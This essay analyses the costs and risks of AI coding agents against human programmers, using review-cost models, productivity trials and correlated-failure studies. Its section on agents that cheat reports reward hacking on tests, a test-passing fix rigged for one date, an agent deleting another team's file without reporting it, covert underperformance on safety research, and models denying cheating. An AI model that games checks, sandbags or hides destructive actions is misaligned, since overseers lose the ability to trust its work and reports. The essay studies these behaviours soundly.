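- d is the chance that the reviewer refuses a faulty attempt.
- f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a sound one.
- c is the cost of making an attempt.
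- v is the cost of reviewing it.
- L is the cost of a fault that escapes, including repairs and any harm to users.

The reviewer can accept a sound attempt, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − f), or miss the fault in a bad one, which happens with probability q(1 − d). The chance that an attempt gets accepted is the sum:

a = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)

If every attempt has the same chance (often untrue in practice), it takes 1/a attempts on average to get one accepted. Each attempt costs c + v, whatever the reviewer decides. A share q(1 − d)/a of the accepted changes are faulty, and each of those costs a further L. The expected cost of an accepted change is therefore

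(c + v + L·q(1 − d)) / a

In this example, a programmer takes 180 minutes to write a change, a colleague takes 20 minutes to review it, and 30% of the programmer's attempts are faulty. An agent's attempt costs the equivalent of 5 minutes of working time and takes 30 minutes to review, and half of its attempts are faulty. For both, the reviewer rejects 60% of the faulty attempts and 10% of the sound ones. The 60% is Boehm and Basili's median for peer reviews, and the other numbers are invented.

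| | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts accepted | 75% | 65% |
| Attempts per accepted change | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Cost of making and reviewing them | 267 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Accepted changes that are faulty | 16% | 31% |

A finished human change takes 267 + 0.16L minutes and a finished agent change takes 54 + 0.31L minutes, where L is the average number of minutes lost to an escaped fault. The agent saves 213 minutes per change before escaped faults are counted, but it lets through about 15 more faulty changes in every hundred. The two totals are equal when L is about 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours of work. The agent takes less time overall if L is below that.

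If the reviewer catches only 40% of the agent's faults, perhaps because its changes are longer, and still catches 60% of the programmer's, the agent's time per finished change, before counting escaped faults, falls from 54 minutes to 47. This is because the reviewer sends fewer attempts back, and a manager who tracked only the time to merge would think things had improved. But 40% of the agent's accepted changes are now faulty, and the break-even point drops to about 15 hours.

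| Cost of one escaped fault | Human | Agent, 60% of faults caught | Agent, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 276 minutes | 72 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 8 hours | 343 | 202 | 239 |
| 24 hours | 497 | 497 | 623 |
| 40 hours | 651 | 792 | 1,007 |

The agent's first attempts are faulty 20 percentage points more often than the programmer's in every row, but the agent costs about a quarter as much as she does in the first row and clearly more than she does in the last. If a better review caught 83% of the agent's faults, 16% of its accepted changes would be faulty, the same as hers, and the agent would be cheaper no matter how much a fault that escaped review cost.

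A team may prefer to give a refused agent change to a programmer instead of letting the agent try again. In the example, this raises the cost to 128 + 0.26L, but the break-even point stays at 24 hours. The new cost is a weighted average of the agent's cost (65%) and the human cost (35%), so it is below the human cost exactly when the agent's cost is.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) defines the same threshold without any model of reviewing. Its "break-even defect cost" is the time saved per task divided by the extra defects that escape per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks has a break-even defect cost of 600 minutes. Measuring it requires timing tasks done with and without the tool, then having someone audit the finished work without knowing which tasks used it.

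### The same two workers in three comparisons

The example also shows how much the choice of checkpoint affects a comparison of error rates.

| Comparison | Agent faulty | Human faulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt against first attempt | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Agent's first attempt against finished human work | 50% | 16% | 3.1 |
| Finished work against finished work | 31% | 16% | 1.9 |

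Comparing an agent's benchmark patch with a merged human change is the middle comparison, and it nearly doubles the agent's apparent disadvantage. When both changes are finished, the programmer still does better on faults. But this comparison also includes the time spent, which is 54 and 267 minutes before counting escaped faults, so the overall result depends on how much time an escaped fault takes up.

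The like-for-like ratios, 1.7 and 1.9, are close because a review multiplies the odds that a change is faulty by the same factor for both workers, (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.44 here. The agent's odds are therefore 2.3 times the programmer's both before and after the review. A reviewer who treats both alike makes both workers' changes safer but doesn't reduce this ratio.

Claimed speedups can also shrink when the time spent checking and redoing work is counted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. According to Lijo, OpenAI's announcement of the test described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, whereas the paper's figure for GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

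One of the paper's formulas adds the model's time to the review time and divides the sum by the success rate. This is the cost model above with a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), so it understates the model's cost by assuming that no fault escapes. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent reviewing human work, which makes the experts look cheaper than they are. Lijo calculates that when an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times, even if the model never fails.

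### What a longer review buys

The example treats review time and the share of faults caught as separate numbers, but a reviewer who reads for longer usually finds more. Lijo takes a simple rule for this from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a fault is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Under this rule, a reviewer who finds 60% of faults in the first half-hour finds 60% of the rest in the second, or 84% altogether. With an hour of review per attempt, the agent's finished change would cost 123 + 0.15L. That is less than the human cost at any value of L, although half of the agent's first attempts are still faulty. Compared with the half-hour review, the longer one pays for itself if an escaped fault costs more than about seven hours.

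The rule is optimistic because it implies that enough reading will reveal any fault, even one that depends on code outside the change, as the departures defect in the booking program does.

Lijo also calculates how long a reviewer who knows the agent's error rate should check each draft to minimise the total time spent. As the agent improves, she should check less, by just enough that faults escape at the same rate as before, so the work gets faster but doesn't end up with fewer faults. This continues until the agent is so reliable that checking takes more time than it saves. If a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with after it escapes, this happens at an error rate of about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent had reached that rate would require auditing 352 of its drafts and finding no faults.

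In this model, a reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because the extra faults take time to deal with. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which checked nine figures in each of a set of business briefs. When told the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test doesn't show whether people would react as strongly.

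As output grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that got a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. This could reflect trust in the AI tools, but each reviewer also had twice as many changes to read.

### Time spent checking and correcting agents' work

Few studies measure correction time directly. The best available figure is probably in METR's *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff inspected 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation or formatting problems, as well as outright faults.

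METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring an agent's submission up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had originally taken 78 minutes to do the whole task. Adding the 5 minutes of running cost and 30 minutes of review from the example brings the total for an agent's change to 77 minutes, almost the same as the maintainers' time, or 61 minutes if it had passed the tests. METR calls its estimates very rough, only four of the inspected submissions had passed the tests, and the agent's model is long out of date. The calculation also leaves out the time for reviewing the maintainers' own work.

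That omission may be large. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of review comments by AI agents, cites earlier research in which developers at Google spent about 60 minutes actively guiding a change from submission to final integration. But adding an hour of review for each worker in the example would raise the human's total to 320 minutes and the agent's to 100, which moves the break-even point only from 24 hours to 25.

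Some of the pull-request studies compared revisions without timing them. Watanabe and colleagues compared merged changes by Claude Code and by people that had needed revision, and found no statistically significant difference in the number of extra commits, lines or files. Nearly half of the revisions to Claude Code's changes fixed bugs. Peralta and colleagues found that half of the merged agent changes in which reviewers stepped in included commits by those reviewers, but could not tell how long this work took.

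He and colleagues measured elapsed time rather than working time. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The extra time may mostly be waiting, since reviewers had become the bottleneck.

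In the same data, spending on Claude Code averaged $856 per developer in April 2026, and developers opened about 44 pull requests each, or roughly $19 per pull request. At an assumed $100 per hour, that equals about 12 minutes of a programmer's time. The $19 includes any spending that never led to a pull request, so the 5 minutes in the example looks somewhat low but not absurd.

Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Technical staff who used its coding agents typically reported saving ten hours in the past week, though the median was three for those who used them only to write code. Of the 67 answers that named a cause of lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output and 18% mentioned checking it. Some of the checking also falls on people who never used the agent.

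The question about hours saved covered only each person's own use of AI. In answer to another question, 55% of respondents said they had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Not all of this material was code, but 1.6 hours is about half of the three hours that coding-only users reported saving.

Evidence from companies on later repairs is mixed. Repair rates stayed flat in He and colleagues' data, but *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* mentions reports by analytics vendors that found more bugs and lower acceptance once they counted later revisions. The vendors only partly disclose their methods.

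### Trials of developer speed

Trials that time people working with and without AI don't need to measure prompting, waiting, checking and correcting separately, because the total time includes them all. Their results have ranged from a large speedup to a clear slowdown.

In early experiments on set tasks, developers with AI finished 21% to 56% faster. The 56% came from a task to build a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes that task as unrepresentative of most software work and reports a METR trial that used real tasks. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The recorded time included any corrections after review.

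With AI allowed, the jobs took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour job, the reviewing and cleanup would take about 11 minutes, which is too little to account for all of the lost time.

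Lijo reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages over the jobs. The share of jobs on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%, because nobody did the same job both with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also did not estimate the cost of faults that escaped review. They relied on the projects' strict reviews to keep the quality of merged work high.

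METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because the people who valued AI most chose not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

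The evidence for 2026 comes mostly from company records, surveys and AI judgements. He et al. estimate that using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, respondents reported a median speed gain of three times, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. This may be because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick to do but matter less. METR also notes that developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

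AI models have also estimated how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) applied this method to 5,305 Claude Code sessions of seven staff members and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher regards as a soft upper limit. Epoch AI used a similar method on OpenAI's public repository for Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced more than an experienced engineer could do in 24 hours without AI. A year earlier, the share was 2%, or only two days out of 101. Epoch also treats its figures as an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

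These studies measure different things, a general problem in this field. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 productivity measures in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

Even so, the results help show how generous the worked example is. Its agent cuts the time per change, before counting escaped faults, by 80%, more than any trial has found for a person working with AI. The next table keeps the example's 267 minutes for the human and its gap in escaped faults (31% against 16%), but replaces the time saved with the published results.

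| Source of the time saving | Time saved | Break-even cost of an escaped fault |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | −19% | None: AI costs more at any value |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 4% | 1.2 hours |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% | 5.4 hours |
| Early experiments on set tasks | 21% to 56% | 6 to 17 hours |
| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | 32% | 9.5 hours |
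| METR's survey, early 2026 | 67% | 20 hours |

The 32% figure is based on the assumption that developers worked the same hours on changes of the same size, but the company's pull requests had grown. The table is probably biased against AI in one respect, because a developer working with an agent may catch many of its faults before submitting the change. Halving the gap in escaped faults would double every threshold. But with savings of this size, a modest increase in escaped faults could cancel the whole gain.

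### Which inputs matter and which are known

The next table shows how the break-even point, 24 hours in the worked example, changes when one input is varied at a time. A higher break-even point is better for the agent.

| Input | Starting value | Worse for the agent | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an agent's attempt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes: 22 hours | 1 minute: 25 hours |
| Time to review it | 30 minutes | 60 minutes: 19 hours | 15 minutes: 27 hours |
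| Sound agent work refused | 10% | 30%: 17 hours | 0%: 29 hours |
| Agent's faulty attempts | 50% | 60%: 14 hours | 40%: 53 hours |
| Human's faulty attempts | 30% | 20%: 16 hours | 40%: 49 hours |
| Agent's faults caught in review | 60% | 40%: 15 hours | 80%: 155 hours |

The agent's running cost and the review time are the easiest inputs to measure, but they affect the result least. Tripling the running cost moves the threshold by less than two hours. The result depends far more on how often each worker's attempts are faulty and how many of the agent's faults the reviewer catches.

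No one has measured how often programmers' first submissions are faulty on the benchmark tasks that agents do. Watanabe and colleagues found a seven-point gap between Claude Code and people, much smaller than the 20 points in the example, but refusals and revisions are only a rough guide to faults.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of agents' faults reviewers catch. The 60% comes from older reviews of human work, and agents' mistakes may be easier or harder to see. A company could measure the share by planting known faults in some agent changes, counting how many reviewers find, and removing the rest before release. The share of sound work that reviewers reject is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the human patches that METR's maintainers rejected were sound.

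The cost of an escaped fault is the hardest input to estimate because the model uses the average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 99 out of 100 escaped faults cost two hours each and the last one costs 2,500. The average is then 27 hours, which is above the 24-hour threshold, so the programmer costs less per finished change even though the typical fault is far below the threshold. A team that had seen only 30 escaped faults would have about a three-in-four chance of never having seen an expensive one. It would then estimate the average at two hours and choose the agent.

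## Why equal error rates can carry unequal risk

If an agent and a programmer each fail on half of their tasks, they could still pose very different risks to a team that relies on them. The risk depends on whether a second attempt would help, whether other workers would fail on the same tasks, how much harm a failure does, and how much work the agent or programmer produces.

### A second attempt at the same task

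An agent's repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, an agent that fails half the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

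If GPT-5 has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it succeeds on half of all the tasks at the first attempt. Within three attempts it succeeds on

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5³) = 62.5%

| Attempts | Success if each is a fresh chance | Success with GPT-5's split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

Both columns assume that someone can recognise a successful attempt. Retries help less in the split because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one GPT-5 never completes. After one failure, that chance is two in three, so the second attempt succeeds only 17% of the time. After two failures, the third attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The cost model used earlier gives every attempt the same chance of success, so it underestimates the cost of retries on tasks like these.

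"Always failed" may be too strong, because METR now runs each agent only six times per task. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs 53% of the time. But agents do fail some tasks even after many attempts. Kwa and colleagues report that in 30 runs, no model resolved the issue from METR's repository that required only simple comments.

In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, agents that were told what went wrong had a recovery rate of only 15.4%, even though such feedback could help more than simply running the agent again. For two further attempts without feedback, GPT-5's split would imply a recovery rate of 25%, while a fresh chance of success on each attempt would imply 75%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but the benchmark result is much closer to the figure from the split.

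Consistent failure also has an advantage. If a team knew which tasks an agent always completes, it could give the agent only those and check them lightly, which it couldn't do with a worker who fails at random. But those tasks are hard to identify beforehand, and their length is little help, since all of GPT-5's tasks were in the same length range.

Much less is known about how people perform when they retry a task. Some of METR's contractors who gave up early would presumably have succeeded if they had kept trying, while those who lacked the expertise would have needed to learn more first. Programmers can learn between attempts, whereas METR's repeated agent runs are independent.

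Handing a task to a second person brings in different knowledge. A contractor resolved the issue that the models could not, though this can be slow when the second person does not know the code. No published figure seems to exist for how often a second programmer succeeds where the first has failed. METR's data could provide an estimate, because several people attempted many of the same tasks.

### The same mistake in many programs

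Handing a failed task to a different AI model may help less than one would expect. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. If two models each succeeded half the time and their individual attempts had the same correlation, the second would succeed on only 13.5% of the tasks the first had failed, compared with 50% if their results were independent. However, some tasks are harder for all models, so a high correlation does not show that the models make the same mistakes.

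When copies of a model make the same mistake, many projects can be affected at once. Suppose that 1,000 hotels each need a booking program, and that each program has a 2% chance of rejecting 29 February. If 1,000 programmers make their mistakes independently, about 20 programs will have the fault, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. If one model writes all the programs and treats the date the same way every time, there is a 98% chance that none has the fault and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average is 20 faulty programs in both cases, but only the model could cause all 1,000 hotels to turn guests away on the same day.

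Real copies of a model fall somewhere in between, since their output varies with the instructions and from one run to the next. A shared fault is also easier to fix in one respect, because once one hotel has found it, the others know what to look for.

Human programmers share blind spots too. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million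 more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

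Knight and Leveson point out that the result comes from a single, fairly small problem. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such faults.

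*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
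| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. Both ratios depend heavily on one very unreliable program in each experiment, which accounts for more than 70% of the expected number, so the agents' lower ratio does not mean that their mistakes overlap less.

Most of the agents' joint failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent tools.

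Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 of the million tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131. But much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 tests. Without that program, the average would have been 173. No group of three failed more than 419 tests, which is also the number of tests that programs in each language failed together. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but it couldn't remove the shared mistake when two of the three programs had it.

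The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be cost (Shape of Code, *reliability via n version programming*, 2026), but AI has made extra versions cheap. Their value depends on how often they fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 12 models for 224 contest-style problems. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, chance alone would give an average overlap of 6 × 6 / 30, or 1.2 tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did.

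A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, this fell to 24%. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. A team that wants a second opinion is therefore better off switching models than just rewording the request.

It is unclear whether this problem will grow as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which mostly used multiple-choice questions, found instead that more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Another multiple-choice test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows how much such agreement can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%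 of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

### When an agent cheats

When researchers count human programmers' defects, they treat every fault as an honest mistake. But AI agents sometimes fail by breaking the rules of a task or tricking the check meant to judge their work, which is known as reward hacking.

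The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

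In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the lowest rate was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. Some models searched the internet for existing solutions or attacked systems outside the task. The institute cautions that such behaviour does not necessarily involve a human-like intention to deceive. The rates depend on the test and the version of the model, and they probably do not carry over to everyday programming, where there may be fewer opportunities to cheat.

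Cheating can lower an agent's measured error rate because a successful cheat can count as a solved task. The US standards agency NIST points out that SWE-bench Verified uses bugs that the projects have since fixed, so an agent with access to a newer version of the code could look up the answer. An agent that passes 80% of its tasks but cheats on a tenth of those passes has solved only 72%.

A cheat is also harder to catch than an ordinary defect because it is designed to pass the check. Suppose the booking program's test tries an arrival on 29 February 2028. A fix that accepts only that 29 February will always pass, whereas an honest but faulty fix might well fail. The test's removal yield for such cheats is zero, however many honest mistakes it catches.

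Agents that work together may not cheat independently either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

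In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This kind of failure differs from both an unintentional mistake and work that wrongly passes a test.

The harm also varies widely between cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. About 17% involved destructive actions, and only 1% involved tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures. The collection also can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well.

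These rates can't be compared with human ones, because data on human defects do not measure deliberate misconduct. A programmer who fakes a test result is unlikely to record it as a defect. People do cut corners, as some of METR's contractors did when they used forbidden AI tools. An agent that cheats in 4% of runs could therefore be more or less honest than the average programmer.

Agents do have the advantage that a company can record everything they do and retest them cheaply. METR searches its run logs for signs of cheating, using language models and keywords, then has several people check the suspicious runs. In Kwa and colleagues' data, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert's time would have cost. An employer could hardly test a programmer a hundred times with the same temptation to cheat, and the programmer would remember the earlier tests.

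But cheating can go undetected even when it is recorded. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in the British tests would not admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. Human review of the logs also takes time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

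### More changes can mean more faults

A lower error rate can still produce more faults if output grows faster than the rate falls:

faults per month = changes per month × faults per change

For example, a team that merges 100 changes a month with a fault in 10% of them gets 10 faulty changes. If agents raise its output to 300 changes and halve the rate to 5%, the team gets 15. The rate would have to fall to 3.3% to keep the number at 10. If the repair rate stays flat, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, repairs therefore increase with output.

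The team may still be better off with more faults if each is easy to repair, because it also has three times as many finished changes. The total number of faults matters more when the people who find and repair them cannot keep up, or when a single fault could do serious damage.

Suppose one change in 10,000 causes a disaster, such as the loss of all customer records. A team that merges 1,000 changes a year then has a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster a year. If agents halve the risk per change but raise output to 5,000 changes a year, the chance is 22%. These figures assume disasters are independent. If changes tend to share the same faults, the average number of disasters stays the same, but more of them happen together. The team is then more likely to have a year without a disaster, and such a year is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.
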